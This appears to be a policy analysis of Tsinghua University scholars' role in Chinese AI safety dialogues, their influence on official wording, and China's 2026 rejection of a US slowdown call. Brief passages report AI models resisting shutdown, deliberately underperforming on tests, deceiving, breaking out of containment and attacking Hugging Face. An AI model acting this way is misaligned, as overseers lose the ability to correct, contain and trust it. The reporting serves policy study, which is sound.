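When the 2023 Bletchley summit created demand for Chinese partners, CISS and I-AIIG were already several years old, so Tsinghua had people whose job was to organise forums and write about foreign rules. Professors at other universities might have had equally good ideas but lacked staff to arrange conferences.

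The competition to become China's safety institute supports this explanation. When Zeng's Beijing-AISI started in September 2024, I-AIIG had already worked with UN agencies and foreign universities for four years. CnAISDA launched only five months later, so Beijing-AISI could hardly have caught up in time.

Some other bodies that organised early also gained a role, as would be expected if early organisation matters. BAAI became an IDAIS host, and CAICT's early work on standards and testing led to a central role in Chinese companies' commitments. Each seems to have become the contact for the kind of work it had started with.

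The explanation fails for the beginning of IDAIS. I-AIIG did not organise the Oxford meeting, and Xue first signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing. The conveners from Tsinghua were Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, whose institutes have other purposes. Nobody looking for a Chinese centre for AI safety would have picked Zhang's institute, AIR, so whoever asked him probably chose him as an individual.

The institutes may also be partly a result of good contacts. Fu and Xiao Qian both had foreign contacts long before they joined CISS. If they had gone to another university in 2018, the Brookings dialogue might well have gone with them.

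### People the organisers already knew

Organisers of small private meetings usually first invite people they know or can reach through a friend. Those people suggest others, and anyone who has come once is easy to invite again. A few early contacts can therefore give one university a large share of the seats, even if no one has compared Chinese institutions.

Tsinghua's scholars were easy to find, since Yao, Zhang and Xue had all spent years in American universities or companies. All three also wrote a paper on AI risk with Bengio, published in October 2023, the month of the Oxford meeting. People who finish a paper together have normally been in touch for some time, so at least some of these contacts must be older than IDAIS.

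Stuart Russell's seat on I-AIIG's academic committee is less helpful as an explanation because the date of his appointment is unconfirmed. The seat may have led him to Tsinghua's scholars if he joined before 2023, but it may be a result of IDAIS if he joined later.

Contacts of this kind should follow a person from one job to the next, and Zeng's seem to have done so. By late 2026 he no longer listed a post at the Academy of Sciences, but he was still working with foreign scholars. They evidently wanted to work with Zeng more than with his institution, and the same is probably true of Yao.

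Personal contacts also explain why Zhang and Fu appear in the dialogues alongside a theoretical computer scientist, though the three come from institutes and fields with little in common. But the university's money, reputation and links to the government are still needed to explain why so many well-connected people were at Tsinghua in the first place.

The evidence for all this is indirect. There is no known published account of how the organisers of IDAIS or Brookings chose their Chinese partners, whom else they asked, or who declined. Scholars at Peking University may have received the same invitations and turned them down. Concordia AI, which organised early safety discussions in Beijing, could have made some of the introductions, but this is also unconfirmed. The ties that appear in participant lists may have formed at the meetings themselves, so they do not establish why people were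 invited.

### The other candidates

Five other Chinese institutions could have become the main contact.

| Institution | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The top place in the Nature Index; Zeng's UN experience and foreign contacts while he was there | Other people of similar prominence in the dialogues |
| Peking University | AI research about as strong as Tsinghua's; membership of CnAISDA | An IDAIS convener, or anyone among the CnAISDA leaders whom AI Frontiers names |
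| Fudan University | Two signatories at the Shanghai meeting in 2025 | Membership of CnAISDA; any IDAIS signature at the three earlier meetings |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Published tests of frontier models; a co-host's role in IDAIS | The standing of an old university; its director's signature on an IDAIS statement |
| CAICT | A ministry behind it; standards, model tests and company commitments | Distance from the government |

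The Academy of Sciences was Tsinghua's closest rival for this role. Zeng sat on the UN's advisory body, briefed the Security Council on AI and belonged to a national committee on AI governance. He had better access to formal international bodies than anyone at Tsinghua. But the Academy's three IDAIS signatures all appear to be his, and it had none in Shanghai, where he did not sign. Tsinghua has several people it can send, including Xue when Yao is unavailable and Fu for discussions of war.

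Peking University is the hardest case to explain, because it does have researchers in the field. One of them, Yang Yaodong, works on aligning AI with human intentions and published 14 papers at leading conferences in the period the university's ranking announcement covers. But the university seems to have lacked a senior figure whom foreigners already associated with AI safety in 2023, and that may be little more than luck.

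Shanghai AI Laboratory is best placed to overtake Tsinghua in technical work. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that the risks and methods in the laboratory's 2025 study had moved closer to those in American and British evaluations. British testers would probably learn more from the laboratory than from a Tsinghua dean. If governments start comparing test results regularly, Tsinghua's experience of organising meetings will matter less, unless Yao's team or the new Qingzhi hub produces comparable work.

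Fudan scholars signed IDAIS statements only when the dialogue met in Shanghai, where the university is based. Distance may have kept them from attending earlier meetings, or the Shanghai hosts may have invited scholars from nearby.

Singer and colleagues stress that Tsinghua's scholars combine scientific, political and diplomatic experience. No other institution in the table is known to bring the same mix to these dialogues. The argument is persuasive, but one can find a unique combination in any institution after it has succeeded. It would be stronger if Tsinghua also led wherever that combination should be useful.

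### The UN seats

In February 2026, the two Chinese seats on the UN's scientific panel went to Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab and Song Haitao of a Shanghai institute. If access to the government were enough, one might well have gone to Tsinghua, since its scholars advised officials and I-AIIG had worked with UN agencies since 2020. Yao would have been the likely choice on scientific standing. Personal contacts with IDAIS's organisers do not predict a Tsinghua seat, because those organisers had no power to appoint anyone to the panel.

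Perhaps nobody from Tsinghua wanted a seat. Xue already headed two institutes and may not have had time to help write a global report. It is unconfirmed whether he or any of his colleagues applied or were proposed. If none of them was a candidate, the result is not evidence that access was unimportant.

Age could explain Yao's absence, since he was 79 at the time of the vote and the term lasts three years. But Xue and Zhang are more than ten years younger, and Tsinghua has many professors who are younger still.

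Geography may also be a reason. Wang's laboratory is in Hangzhou and Song's institute is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government may have wanted people from outside the capital. But geography can't explain why neither Chinese member of the UN's earlier advisory body came from Tsinghua, since both worked in Beijing.

Alternatively, the government may spread such roles on purpose, as Singer and colleagues think it did with CnAISDA. Officials might have preferred the UN seats to go elsewhere once Tsinghua had become CnAISDA's contact point. This fits the known appointments better than the other replies, but it would fit almost any result in which Tsinghua didn't get everything. No official is known to have confirmed it.

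Beijing does not seem to have avoided scholars who talk about human extinction, as Yao does. Zeng signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023 and still joined the UN's advisory body that October.

So access to the government does not seem to be enough to win a formal post. Tsinghua has generally done better when foreign scholars or its own institutes chose the participants than when governments or the UN did. South Korea's invitation to CISS in 2024 is one exception, but the most important is CnAISDA, which had government support and still came to be centred on Tsinghua. It is not publicly known whether an official chose Tsinghua for that role or Yao and Xue offered to answer the letters.

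## How much do these scholars influence Chinese policy, and how freely do they speak?

Xue Lan has the clearest official role in Chinese AI policy among the best-known Tsinghua scholars. He is a counsellor of the State Council and chairs an expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao has no comparable post on record, but Xi Jinping has publicly praised him. Neither man can decide policy, so the best test of their influence is whether their ideas appear in official texts and rules.

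### Advisory posts and a letter from Xi

As a counsellor, Xue can advise the cabinet, which is free to ignore him. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the cabinet. It is unconfirmed how often officials consult him, or whether they have ever asked him about frontier AI. Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024*, a conference profile, lists his fields as crisis management, science policy and global governance, so officials may well ask him about other subjects.

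The expert committee deals directly with AI and advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. As chair, Xue can presumably influence which subjects it takes up and what goes into its texts. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that he "was" the chair, but Kuo still introduced him as chair in *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview recorded in June 2026.

The committee can publish principles, but the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and other bodies make the binding rules. Zeng Yi is also a member of the committee, so its texts don't reflect only Tsinghua's views.

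The government published Xi's letter to Yao in mid-2024 and titled it a reply, so Yao had presumably written first. According to Singer and colleagues, Xi praised Yao's scientific work, and they don't mention any comment on AI safety. The letter gave Yao no powers, but it probably helps him when he warns about AI, because even an official who finds the warnings exaggerated has good reason to hear him out.

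### Human control

In 2019, Fu Ying led the development of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Two years later Xue's committee published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, with a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and Singer and colleagues consider the norms the first significant sign of that worry in Chinese policy.

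The norms are the best evidence that a Tsinghua scholar helped shape official wording, since Xue chaired the body that published them. It is unconfirmed whether he, another member or a ministry official proposed the phrase about human control. The phrase is also broad enough to cover everyday cases, such as a bank that lets software reject loan applications with no employee able to overrule it. The ministry could have approved the phrase with such cases in mind, without considering human extinction.

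In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that China must "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the English text that MIRI quotes. The 2021 norms use the same words in translation. But other Chinese officials had been expressing the idea for years. A vice minister did so at Bletchley, and China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi's speechwriters could have taken the phrase from any of several official texts. Xue's committee helped bring it into official use, but there is no evidence that it passed directly from the committee to Xi.

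The norms also had little visible effect on the rules that came next. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, when it required clear labels on synthetic content. Singer and colleagues write that the priority at the time was "content security", which meant keeping AI output from undermining the Party's control of information.

### Monitoring and early warning

Nine months after the Party's plenum set an AI safety goal in July 2024, the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, held its second study session on AI. The official summary of the session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The plenum's goal doesn't mention monitoring or early warning.

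| Date | Text | Wording | Link to Tsinghua scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | IDAIS statement, Beijing | Red lines, registration of large models | Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu signed |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | None documented |
| September 2024 | IDAIS statement, Venice | Early-warning thresholds | Yao, Xue and Fu signed |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch document | "Early warning thresholds" in English, "early warning" in Chinese | Yao's and Xue's institutes organised the launch |
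| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" | None documented |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | None documented |

The Venice statement cannot have influenced the plenum's wording, because it came two months after the plenum. The Beijing statement came four months before, and its signatories had presented it to senior officials. Registration is a form of supervision, so the signatories may have contributed to the wording. But the plenum's goal is so general that it could have come from almost anyone who wanted AI regulated.

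The case for influence on the Politburo is stronger. CnAISDA had asked for early warning about catastrophic AI systems only two months before. Its Chinese text, which has no word for "threshold", is also closer to the Politburo's language than its English text is. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues wrote that a recent speech by Xi suggested that CnAISDA's group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. They don't name any Tsinghua scholar who briefed the Politburo.

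A shared source is at least as likely. Monitoring, warning and response are the usual stages of disaster management, and the plenum had treated AI as a public safety matter, so officials may have applied a familiar scheme to a new danger. Xue studies crisis management and knows that scheme well. Even if he suggested the wording, he may have taken it from Chinese emergency planning rather than from the scientists' dialogues.

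The scholars' proposal came before the official wording and may have made it easier to adopt. But neither the Politburo's phrase nor Xi's in July 2026 includes the most specific part of the proposal, a threshold for AI models. A threshold would be better evidence of the scholars' influence because it goes beyond ordinary disaster planning.

Chinese standards writers have since moved closer to the scientists' specific fears. On 14 September 2026 TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. According to MIRI, the framework lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. It also covers reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment.

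Yao, Xue and others had made deception their main subject in Shanghai 14 months earlier. But TC260 drew on reports from industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. The scholars and the standards writers were probably reacting to much the same evidence.

### Agile governance

Xue is also known for "agile governance", an approach to regulating technology that changes faster than the law. Kuo calls him one of the concept's intellectual architects in Chinese policymaking.

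Xue told Kuo that regulators traditionally review all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, and then send a draft to experts and stakeholders. By the time they finish, the technology has changed. He thinks AI is a special case because new frontier models now appear within months or even weeks of each other, and because it is hard to name a part of life that AI won't affect.

His remedy is for regulators to issue imperfect rules quickly, use a light touch and treat companies as partners, the approach he had described to Senator Sanders in April.

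China's AI rules fit the part about speed fairly well. The government regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI one after another, without waiting for a general AI law. It also softened its restrictive draft rules on generative AI before they took effect. The final version of July 2023 gave development and safety equal emphasis, at a time when the Party wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. In the interview, Xue and Kuo compared this modular approach with the European Union's comprehensive law and the patchwork of rules in the United States.

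The light touch is less evident in rules about political content. Kyle Chan of Brookings writes that developers must register most new public-facing models with the government, and that the models must pass a series of tests before release. Kuo also raised the 2021 crackdown on Chinese technology companies, and asked whether it was a failure of the regulatory model or another kind of agility. Speed alone gives companies little reassurance, because a government that can relax rules quickly can also impose them quickly.

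It is unclear how much Xue's concept shaped these rules. Ministries may issue rules piece by piece because they can't agree on a larger law, and Xue may have named and justified what they were already doing. In May 2026, the government confirmed it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier*. That law would be harder to revise than the rules Xue describes, unless it leaves the details to ministries.

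Xue's wider view of AI is close to the government's. In June 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, he said that people pay too much attention to competition between frontier models and too little to how slowly companies and universities adopt AI. He compared AI without data centres, energy and regulation to cars without roads or petrol stations. He thought that governance lagged badly behind the technology, but he wanted to improve it partly to help AI spread.

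### The American call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to slow down in developing frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Chinese officials and state media rejected the idea within days.

The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reports that Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On 14 September China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Its editorial writers thought the Americans wanted to hold back Chinese AI, win friendlier policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun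 spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion. Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, reported in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* that he made a wider American lead over China a condition of slowing AI development. He wanted to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad or distilling American models. He expected these steps to widen the lead considerably within three to five years. He also wanted the United States to discuss safety with China, but few governments would welcome a safety plan that required them to fall further behind.

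Beijing's dismissal of the proposal is therefore weak evidence that it dismissed the danger. TC260 published its new framework on the day of Guo's remarks. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework describes a tendency in AI towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. This was also one of Amodei's main reasons for caution. China Daily ended by calling for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone.

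The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI the same weekend. He complained that some countries cite national security to deny others advanced technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says on its podcast that he also addressed some existential risks. The Insider, a Russian news site, presents the essay as part of the response to Amodei, but because it ran in an official magazine, Chen probably finished it before Amodei's essay appeared.

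Global Times quoted several Chinese experts against the slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicts that no company will really slow down because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (Global Times, 2026) draws on interviews with researchers including Liu Dian of Fudan University, who said that strict testing and audits would burden newcomers more than established companies. Neither article is known to quote anyone from Tsinghua.

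Sun Chenghao of CISS was the only Tsinghua scholar known to have commented that month. Speaking to Lianhe Zaobao, he objected that Amodei had framed AI safety as a matter of rivalry between China and the United States. He accepted that the proposed restrictions could have legitimate security and intellectual property grounds, but said they would become competition policy if the real test was whether they delayed Chinese progress. He suggested starting with limited risks that both sides want to avoid and can verify.

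Sun's criticism was compatible with the foreign ministry's position but much more careful than the editorials. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue made no known public comment on the proposal in September. They may have declined to comment, spoken only in private, or not been asked, so their silence doesn't show that they agreed with Beijing or with Amodei.

Xue did address the subject in December, after Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November. He moderated a panel in Hong Kong at the annual governance forum, which Tsinghua organised with two other universities. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said there that "development is paramount". He wanted to restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and the market, and incident reporting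 to be mandatory.

Xue said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but he did not favour slowing down, according to a Turkish report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. In July he had avoided a question about whether a pause could work, but by December his answer was close to the official one.

He also warned that companies may not know in advance when a leading model will cross the limits set for it, according to Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post. This weakens Gao's proposal because, if it is correct, regulators can't reliably identify the dangerous systems beforehand and restrict only those. It could be an argument for slowing down, but also for better testing, which Xue has long supported.

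### Party leadership and room to disagree

Tsinghua is a state university under Party leadership. Singer and colleagues write that research priorities stay in line with national objectives because university presidents are generally Party officials.

Officials also often attend these events. Official observers have joined the talks with Brookings, a Chinese diplomat spoke at I-AIIG's event in Geneva, and an official of the economic planning agency appeared at CnAISDA's session in 2025. The scholars know that the government can hear them. This may be useful to foreign participants, who usually want the government to hear the discussion, but it makes scholars' public remarks a poor guide to what they would say in private.

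These scholars are clearly allowed to warn about human extinction. Yao gave his warning about elimination at the opening ceremony of the 2024 World AI Conference, a major event for China's AI industry. Zeng Yi signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments, and a Chinese academic website still listed him in March 2025 as a member of the national committee that Xue chairs.

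Scholars can also criticise Chinese policy to some extent. Xue has said that governance lags behind the technology, and Xiao Qian wrote in an American magazine that China had published no clear agenda for its AI talks with the United States. Both criticisms could help the government pursue its existing goals more effectively. None of Yao, Zhang, Xue or Fu is known to have publicly opposed a leadership decision on AI, or criticised the censorship that much of Chinese AI regulation serves.

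This record may reflect the scholars' agreement with the leadership on these questions, or they may keep their objections for private advice. It is hard to tell which from outside. Xue would most naturally give such advice in his work as a counsellor, but none of it is public.

### Advocates, representatives or outsiders

Singer and colleagues make the best case that the scholars are sincere advocates who are gaining influence. They describe CnAISDA as a victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and they consider those people's concern authentic. Since that study appeared, official language has moved closer to the scholars' position. Xi has spoken of preventing loss of control, and TC260 has written about deception and self-improvement.

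The weakness of this case is that officials who read the news in 2026 had reason to worry about AI even if they had never heard of IDAIS. Chan reports that the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks could now threaten critical infrastructure, and pointed to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official at the Cyberspace Administration spoke of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents in which models had broken out of tests. The scholars may still have helped officials understand the news.

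A less flattering view is that the government values the scholars mainly for giving China a seat in talks abroad. Much of the evidence for this view comes from the same Carnegie researchers, so the disagreement mostly reflects one team's uncertainty. They think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. In AI Frontiers, they write that many observers took the plenum's goal as a sign that China would create an institute to test frontier models, but that China got "more of an engagement platform" instead. They found that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against global risks.

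This describes CnAISDA better than it describes Xue. His committee published its norms in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, when China had no foreign safety institutes to match. His ideas about regulation also concern Chinese companies and ministries more than foreign conferences. The government evidently finds him useful at home, though its reasons may have little to do with frontier risk.

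Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry instead about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and AI that makes users dependent or stirs up unrest. Chinese rules mostly address these dangers. He adds that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. If he is right, Yao could warn of extinction for years without changing policy much, because the officials listening to him are focused on other problems.

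Chan's argument fits the rules up to 2025 well but the events of 2026 less well. He acknowledges limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, and the TC260 framework is a stronger sign than most because a standards body wrote it for domestic use. According to the press reports, the Chinese experts at the Hong Kong panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with self-improvement.

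The remaining gap may be more about remedies than risks. Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Xue's remarks in December are consistent with that position. Tsinghua scholars have gone further abroad by signing the London statement, which would delay the release of a model that failed a safety test. So far officials have adopted the scholars' language about danger more readily than any measure that would hold back a Chinese company.
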